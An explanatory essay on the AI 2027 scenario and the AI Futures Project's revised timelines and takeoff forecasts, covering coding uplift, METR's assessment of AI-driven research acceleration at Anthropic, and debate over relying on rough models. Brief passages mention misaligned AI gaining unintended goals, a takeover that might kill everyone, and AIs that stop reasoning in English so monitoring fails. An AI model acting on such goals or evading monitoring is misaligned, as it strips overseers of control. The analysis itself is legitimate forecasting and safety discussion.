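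Very little of the five-year shift came from news about AI. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had assumed, and almost all the rest came from the authors changing their minds about how to model research. This counts against the 2025 model, because they could have made most of these changes before publication. Newspapers that took the later dates as a sign of disappointing AI progress had also mostly misread them.

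Lifland's overall median for the AC was over a year later than the model's, because he expected undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had.

### A slower takeoff, with fewer extremes

The new model also gave a slower median takeoff. The authors compared how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes in the two models once AIs do all the research. In the 2025 takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, while in the new model's median case each takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves.

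If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over three months in total at a ratio of 0.7 and 26 months at a ratio of 1.2.

The ratio depends on how much better the best researchers are than median ones at choosing experiments, how quickly AIs improve at this as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The authors attributed most of the change to a new estimate of how quickly AIs improve. They based it on how fast AIs had moved through the human range on other skills, whereas in the old model they had worked backward from a guess about how long humans would need.

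They remained very unsure. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the 2025 model. Among simulations where the SC arrived in 2027, 35% had a speedup at least that sharp. An early SC therefore still tends to be followed by a fast takeoff, partly because the same inputs make AI's help more powerful both before and after the SC.

Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because the new model lets the company's computing power grow. More chips still drive progress even if better software alone can't keep it accelerating. Lifland's overall forecast was a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the AC and a 60% chance within three years.

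### Earlier dates in 2026

When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo thought progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He doubted that companies could keep expanding the training in which AIs practise tasks so rapidly. But he also had private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and he expected to move his dates somewhat earlier within a few months.

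The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December 2025 and April 2026. Eli Lifland's moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), also changed the method by adding two alternatives to the time horizon for estimating when an AC would arrive. Its authors preferred *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it.

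An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolated the part above 1. In the simplest version, this part doubles at regular intervals:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC and a doubling time of five months. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one of his inputs at a time shows which ones matter:

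| Change | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An AC's uplift is 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| The present uplift is 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| The present uplift is 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |

The choice of endpoint matters much less for uplift than for time horizons, where Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80. The weak point is the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' own estimates averaged 4 in an April 2026 survey.

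The five-month doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys. The median answer in an earlier survey was 1.25, and the models that the two surveys asked about were seven months apart. Taken literally, the answers imply that the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The authors raised this doubling time to three and a half months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far above Anthropic's usual trend. They argued that if employees always exaggerate by the same amount, the growth rate could still be about right.

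But the earlier survey's figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later survey's was a geometric mean. METR (2026) had also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Kokotajlo's figure of five months allows for some of this, since he gave weight to Lifland's and Greenblatt's impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

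The other new method used revenue. AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. AIs were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters guessed how much a company with an AC would earn and worked out the score that implied. Revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins from serving them. To allow for such factors, the forecasters assumed revenue would grow fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

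With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three and each method only sets the finishing line in a model whose other parts stay the same. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have been biased without noticing.

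Kokotajlo's overall median for the AC was now November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

These medians assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. Before August, the authors hadn't agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing development, so a small part of the change since 2025 may come from settling that question. The August model also counts the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

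### How far behind the story is reality?

The authors have also used the story to make forecasts, by checking how fast its predictions are coming true. They give each measurable prediction a pace. If progress that takes nine months in the story takes a year in reality, the pace is 75%.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. It grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project considered this a worse measure. By July, the preliminary estimate had risen to about 75% with more data, and in August the authors gave a range of 70% to 90%.

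The grading result depends on which predictions are included. The authors' least accurate prediction was about public concern about AI, at least in the survey they had chosen, but public concern has no direct effect on how fast AI improves. The August grading also dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from 2025.

AI 2027 was partly accurate about events. The authors thought the early 2026 chapter, about coding automation, was very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, had mostly not come true. But Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story.

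In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after April 2025. At a constant 80% of the scenario's pace, it would take almost 29 months and arrive in September 2027.

| Pace | SC (March 2027 in the story) | ASI (December 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 70% | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 80% | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 90% | June 2027 | April 2028 |

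AI Futures Project calculated that a 75% pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The same pace would bring a superhuman coder in about November. The Automated Coder date is probably earlier because that milestone is easier.

The last column is much less reliable than the middle one. The authors based 2025 and 2026 mainly on steady trends, so it makes sense to measure a pace for those years. In 2027, the story's progress depends on AI speeding up its own development, and chip supplies and benchmark scores are weak evidence of how strong that effect will be. At 80% of the story's pace, its nine-month takeoff would last eleven months. But if the real progress multipliers were half the story's, it would last eighteen months.

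In the February grading, AI's speedup of research was at only 17% of what the story had predicted, while revenue was at about 80%. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. AI Futures Project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would reduce the pace of research even before counting any speedup from AI.

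The scenario could also prove too slow. Progress has been running at 75% of the scenario's pace, but it could catch up and pass it once AI starts to speed up research substantially. In November 2026, the authors decided that this was happening.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

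The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterward. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

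METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic said the removed details could help its competitors.

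Anthropic wrote in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the removed evidence.

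By contrast, in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But a month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported.

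The two companies used different measures, so both could be right about themselves. Google DeepMind's result fits the takeoff forecast's assumption that faster coding alone speeds up research much less than proportionally. It is weaker evidence against the scenario as a whole, which needs only one leading company to accelerate, but it makes Anthropic's figure a riskier guide to the speed of the whole field.

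### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's findings within a week. They calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this figure is to keep 80% of the 0.9 gain in METR's estimate of 1.9, which gives 1.72. The same calculation gives only 1.3 if the true acceleration is 1.4.

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires making employees much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

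The lead looks smaller when calculated from the story's own numbers. If AI speeds up only the half of progress that comes from algorithms, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a progress multiplier of 2.4. The story gives its two best models multipliers of 2 and 3 in January 2027, about three months after METR's investigation ended, and 2.4 falls between them. Lifland and colleagues must have converted the figures differently.

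The finding was a serious failure for their model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November 2026. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
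| Extrapolate the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much extra uplift each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

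The straight-line estimates fall on either side of the story's date of August 2027. They could be too late because they leave out any further acceleration from AI, but they also depend on METR's estimate being roughly correct and the recent rate lasting.

February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. Few runs pass the filter, and in the typical one that does, AIs already matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. If the model failed to predict the speedup because its structure is wrong, selecting the runs that fit won't fix the model. The date also moved later when the authors additionally required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026.

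All the authors nevertheless concluded that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This was a large change for Lifland, whose August median for the easier AC milestone had been January 2030.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the new dates moved in the right direction but went too far. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift such dates a lot. He was also puzzled that METR's report had changed so many minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

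## If the timelines model is wrong, how much of the story falls with it?

The April 2025 timelines model was wrong in several ways, and correcting it removed much of its support for 2027. With Lifland's inputs, the time horizon method's chance of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Assuming about a 50% chance that superintelligence (ASI) would follow such an early SC within a year, the chance of both fell from about 28% to 15%.

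Someone who distrusts the model completely would reject the 30% as well. But most of the story is about what happens once a superhuman coder (SC) exists, and much of that doesn't depend on when the SC arrives.

### What each part of the story rests on

The calendar date loses the most support. It keeps some, because Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 before the model existed, and later methods, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers, don't use the 2025 code. Without the model, though, the April 2025 case for 2027 was largely the judgement of a forecaster with a good record, which is some evidence but hard for anyone else to check.

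The speed of the takeoff is a separate question, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and estimated the later steps without using the timelines simulation. The two forecasts also use different progress multipliers for an SC. Lifland's median was 8.5 in the timelines forecast, while the takeoff forecast used 5.

The coding error in the timelines model would hardly change the takeoff forecast either, because the forecast's multiplier starts well above 1. Halfway from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the corrected formula would give a multiplier of 10.8 instead of 11.2.

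The reason the superhuman coder (SC) is late matters more. If companies get less capability from their computing power and research than the model assumed, the takeoff will probably be slow too, as the authors expected. If a war or a new law delays the SC, the delay is little evidence of how fast AI research would go afterwards.

The scale of deployment would be mostly unaffected, because Dean's estimates of chip production don't depend on a superhuman coder. Those estimates have also held up so far. If no superhuman coder arrives in 2027, a leading company could still run hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model. The copies would be less capable, so the company would have less reason to move chips from serving customers to its own research, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

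The plot of misalignment and rivalry has little to do with the timelines model. Whether an AI acquires goals its makers didn't intend depends on how they train it, and what it does after a takeover is a separate question. Lifland told AXRP that when they wrote the story, many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%. He puts it below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. So the racing ending is doubtful even if every date is right.

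Some parts of the plot do need a fast takeoff. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists what he came to believe while working on the story. The table shows what would happen to five of these claims if the superhuman coder (SC) came several years late.

| Claim | What it depends on | If the SC is several years late |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking will alarm governments before AI bioweapons do | The order in which AIs acquire skills | Unchanged |
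| Open-source AIs won't keep superintelligence in check | A takeoff about as short as the leaders' lead of one or two years | Fails if the takeoff is also much slower |
| A few company insiders will determine whether AI is safe | Too little time for campaigns or laws | Weaker |
| AIs that stop reasoning in English are dangerous | Whether people can monitor the AIs' reasoning | Unchanged |
| Superintelligent AIs could transform industry in about a year | Wartime precedent, money and government support | Mostly unchanged |

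The open-source claim depends heavily on takeoff speed. Lifland's median estimate for the time from full coding automation to ASI was two years, but he gave about a one in five chance that it would take ten years or more. In a ten-year takeoff, open-source AIs that were a year or two behind would be much closer in ability to the leading ones than they are in the story.

Alexander himself was sceptical of the industrial claim. The main precedent was Ford's Willow Run factory, which was building a bomber every hour three years after the US government asked for it. AI 2027 assumes superintelligent AIs could manage a similar conversion in one year. That may be too optimistic, but it would be equally so in 2027 or 2035.

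### Would a later date change the implications?

When the authors decided not to move the story to 2028, they thought a later date would leave its implications unchanged. A one-year delay would change little about the computing power, since the company would have all the chips in Dean's forecast plus a few more months' worth.

For a longer delay, the table extends Dean's figures past 2027 using added assumptions. These are that the leading company keeps 20% of the world's AI chips and that chips last four years. From 2028, factories also make 1.25 times as many chips each year as the year before, and each year's chips are 1.35 times as efficient as the last.

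| SC arrives | Leading company's computing power | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 7 million H100e | 3.4 times |
| March 2028 | 24 million H100e | 1.9 times |
| March 2030 | 80 million H100e | 1.7 times |

A company that built an SC in 2030 would have over ten times as many chips as OpenBrain but would be adding to them more slowly. The extra chips would help with experiments, which may be the tightest limit on automated research. But an SC that took longer to build would probably have needed more training compute, so each copy might also need more compute to run. Better software would also have to provide more of the acceleration. Some of these effects would speed up takeoff and others would slow it down. The 2025 takeoff forecast can't be used to compare their sizes because it holds computing power fixed.

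Slower compute growth also makes delays longer. Suppose a company turns out to need ten times as much training compute as it has. It would get there in under two years if its compute grew 3.4-fold a year, but would take about four years if it grew 1.8-fold a year.

Growth in the number of researchers has a similar limit. Lifland told AXRP that Anthropic's research staff had been perhaps tripling each year, which couldn't continue into the 2030s. He said he would forecast significantly earlier dates if companies could keep expanding at the present rate. A company that narrowly missed an SC in 2027 might therefore have to wait much longer than a year.

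The gap between OpenBrain and China could change too. OpenBrain feels pressure to race because China has stolen Agent-2 and is only months behind. Dean expected China to have about 12% of the world's AI computing power through 2027, with its own factories producing chips about three years behind Nvidia's. His forecast doesn't extend to 2030, by which time export controls might have left China further behind or helped it build a competitive industry.

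A delay would also give companies more time to protect their models. In the story, OpenBrain's security has improved by mid-2026 to a level meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached that level, because they weren't yet secure against current AI agents. A theft like the one in the story could still happen in 2030, but the thieves might face better defences, or have better AIs to help them.

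The politics would change the most. A two-year delay would put the Oversight Committee's vote under a new president, and legislators would have had more time to learn about AI. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. The claim that a handful of company insiders will decide everything also becomes harder to defend if a superhuman coder is still several years away.

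The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, depends on such political change. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but the American and Chinese governments choose to delay it until 2040. Its authors extended the AI Futures Model to estimate how limits on computing power would affect progress.

The new scenario is a recommendation, so it doesn't mean the authors now expect a long delay. But they consider it plausible enough to aim for.

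The basic safety warning still holds under all these changes. If developers can't tell what goals their AIs have, a superhuman AI researcher in 2032 is dangerous for the same reason as one in 2027. A later date mainly weakens the claim that there is almost no time to reduce the danger.

### What is a flawed model worth?

Alexander's phrase "research-backed debate contribution" is hard to reconcile with the view that the timelines model was mostly a side check. If the story's date barely depended on the model, the model's errors do little to weaken the case for that date, but even a perfect model would have done little to strengthen it. A supporter can't consistently cite the model as the research behind the date and also treat its failure as irrelevant.

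Lifland conceded part of this in the discussion after titotal's critique, saying that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the supplements' length as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought this was mostly justified, but that people could read too much into it. A critic replied that the research had informed the forecasts, but the publicity gave the impression that the forecasts followed from the research.

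Lifland also considered adding a warning that many of the inputs were guesses. He hesitated because readers might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, and he admitted this could be motivated reasoning. The authors added a warning in December 2025. They had counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks after publication, a figure titotal quotes.

titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction. He objected to people presenting a rough model as rigorous research and to others "basing life decisions" on it, which he had seen happen. As a physicist, he expected a model to have strong theoretical reasons behind it, or a record of matching existing data, before anyone relied on its predictions. He thought this one had neither. He advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would go badly wrong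 if their forecast did.

He declined to offer a model of his own because he thought it would also be shaky and would encourage overconfidence. He did say he was confident that better software alone couldn't produce a runaway takeoff. If he is right, far more of the story than its date is wrong, but he doesn't argue for that view of takeoff in his critique of the timelines model.

Lifland, writing for himself and Kokotajlo, replied that theirs was the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged others to produce a better one. They had published it so that people could see their reasoning, criticise it and build on it. He didn't think the critique overturned the core conclusion that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility. His revised versions from May 2025 still put the chance at roughly 25% to 40%. He later told AXRP that titotal had found some real problems but was too dismissive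 of this kind of work.

One critic answered that even the best available model may be too poor to use. Lifland agreed that a model's absolute quality matters, but thought that its quality compared with the alternatives was also important in deciding whether to publish it.

A writer who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but defended acting on such forecasts, arguing that doing nothing about AI, as most people do, is also a bet on how it will develop. The writer found that the life decisions people attributed to short timelines were mostly modest, such as saving less for a few years or postponing children. The writer also argued that a talented student who left university to work on AI safety would probably be fine even if AGI took decades.

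The writer also doubted that AI governance has plans that work well whether AGI comes soon or late. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might go into state politics or try to work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. A compromise between the two could be a poor choice in either case.

Other commenters argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none, because numbers persuade people even when they shouldn't. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Another example was a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which politicians used to justify austerity in Europe. The paper's spreadsheet left five of about twenty countries out of an average.

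One of these commenters suggested that, rather than do nothing, people use many models, including some in which AI progress stalls, and give this one very little weight. Another thought it reasonable to use *AI 2027* to argue that people shouldn't dismiss an early date, but not to move a large share of charitable spending towards preparing for 2027. That commenter also worried that people would use the forecast to justify a more hostile policy towards China, which might make a war more likely. A defender of the forecast replied that intuition has no special status either, and that people should compare it with the model.

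How accurate the model needs to be depends on the decision. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the danger. Suppose a precaution would prevent a $100 million loss if a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027, and would be useless otherwise. It would be worth paying up to $55 million for it at the model's original probability of 55%, $30 million at the corrected 30%, and $10 million at 10%.

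If the precaution costs $2 million, a government should take it at any of these probabilities, so the model's errors don't affect the decision. If it costs $40 million, the errors reverse the decision. Some measures, such as racing China, could also do serious damage if the forecast is wrong, and a government should weigh that damage along with the price.

A serious possibility of an SC by 2027 is therefore enough to justify a good deal of preparation. But the case for that possibility doesn't depend on Lifland's model. One of titotal's six curves, which continues the 2024–25 trend at a constant rate, reaches the lower of the two thresholds for an SC in mid-2027, and METR's later data haven't ruled it out. The 2025 model was too weak to help much with decisions that depend on whether the probability is 15% or 50%.

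### Healthy updating or a model that fits anything?

Since publication, the authors have moved their dates several years later and then earlier again. On a favourable reading, they were responding to evidence in both directions. They paid critics who found mistakes, published the corrections even when these made the story look less likely, and kept a public record of their old forecasts.

The forecasters also gave reasons for their revisions. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because METR had updated its measurements and newly tested models had continued the faster trend. They were also influenced by the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

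Throughout these changes, the probability of 2027 never became negligible. After the May 2025 revision, Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast described the probability of a superhuman coder by then as "lower but still substantial". Lifland told AXRP that when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030, Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2027. This is not suspicious in itself, because a very uncertain forecaster can move her median by two years and still give an early date a fair chance.

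A less favourable reading is that the model has so many adjustable inputs that its forecasts can match whatever its authors believe. For example, in the same April update, Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, although nobody had measured the required horizon before or after the change. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by just over six months.

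From November 2020 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's stated medians all fell between 2027 and 2030, although his methods and evidence changed almost completely. He may have judged the timeline well from the start, or fitted each new method to what he already believed.

Lifland's record is better evidence that the modelling can change someone's mind rather than just confirm his opinion. AI Futures Project reports that he moved his AGI median from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than he expected. In 2025 he pushed it back after the corrections, and again after seeing early results from the AI Futures Model.

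It is still hard to say what evidence would have refuted the forecasts. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the authors less uncertain, AI Futures Project expected that it should on average. But if AI seemed to be developing more slowly, they might become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. Slower progress could therefore lead to a later and wider forecast, which would be even harder to contradict.

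The strongest evidence against the criticism that the AI Futures Model could fit anything is that it clearly failed to predict the speedup its authors inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic. AI was speeding up research more than the model predicted, so the failure made the story's dates look more plausible even though it made the model look worse.

The story's successes don't show that the timelines model is right either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026. *AI 2027* based that part of the story mainly on existing trends and its authors' own judgement, so it would deserve the same credit without the timelines simulation.
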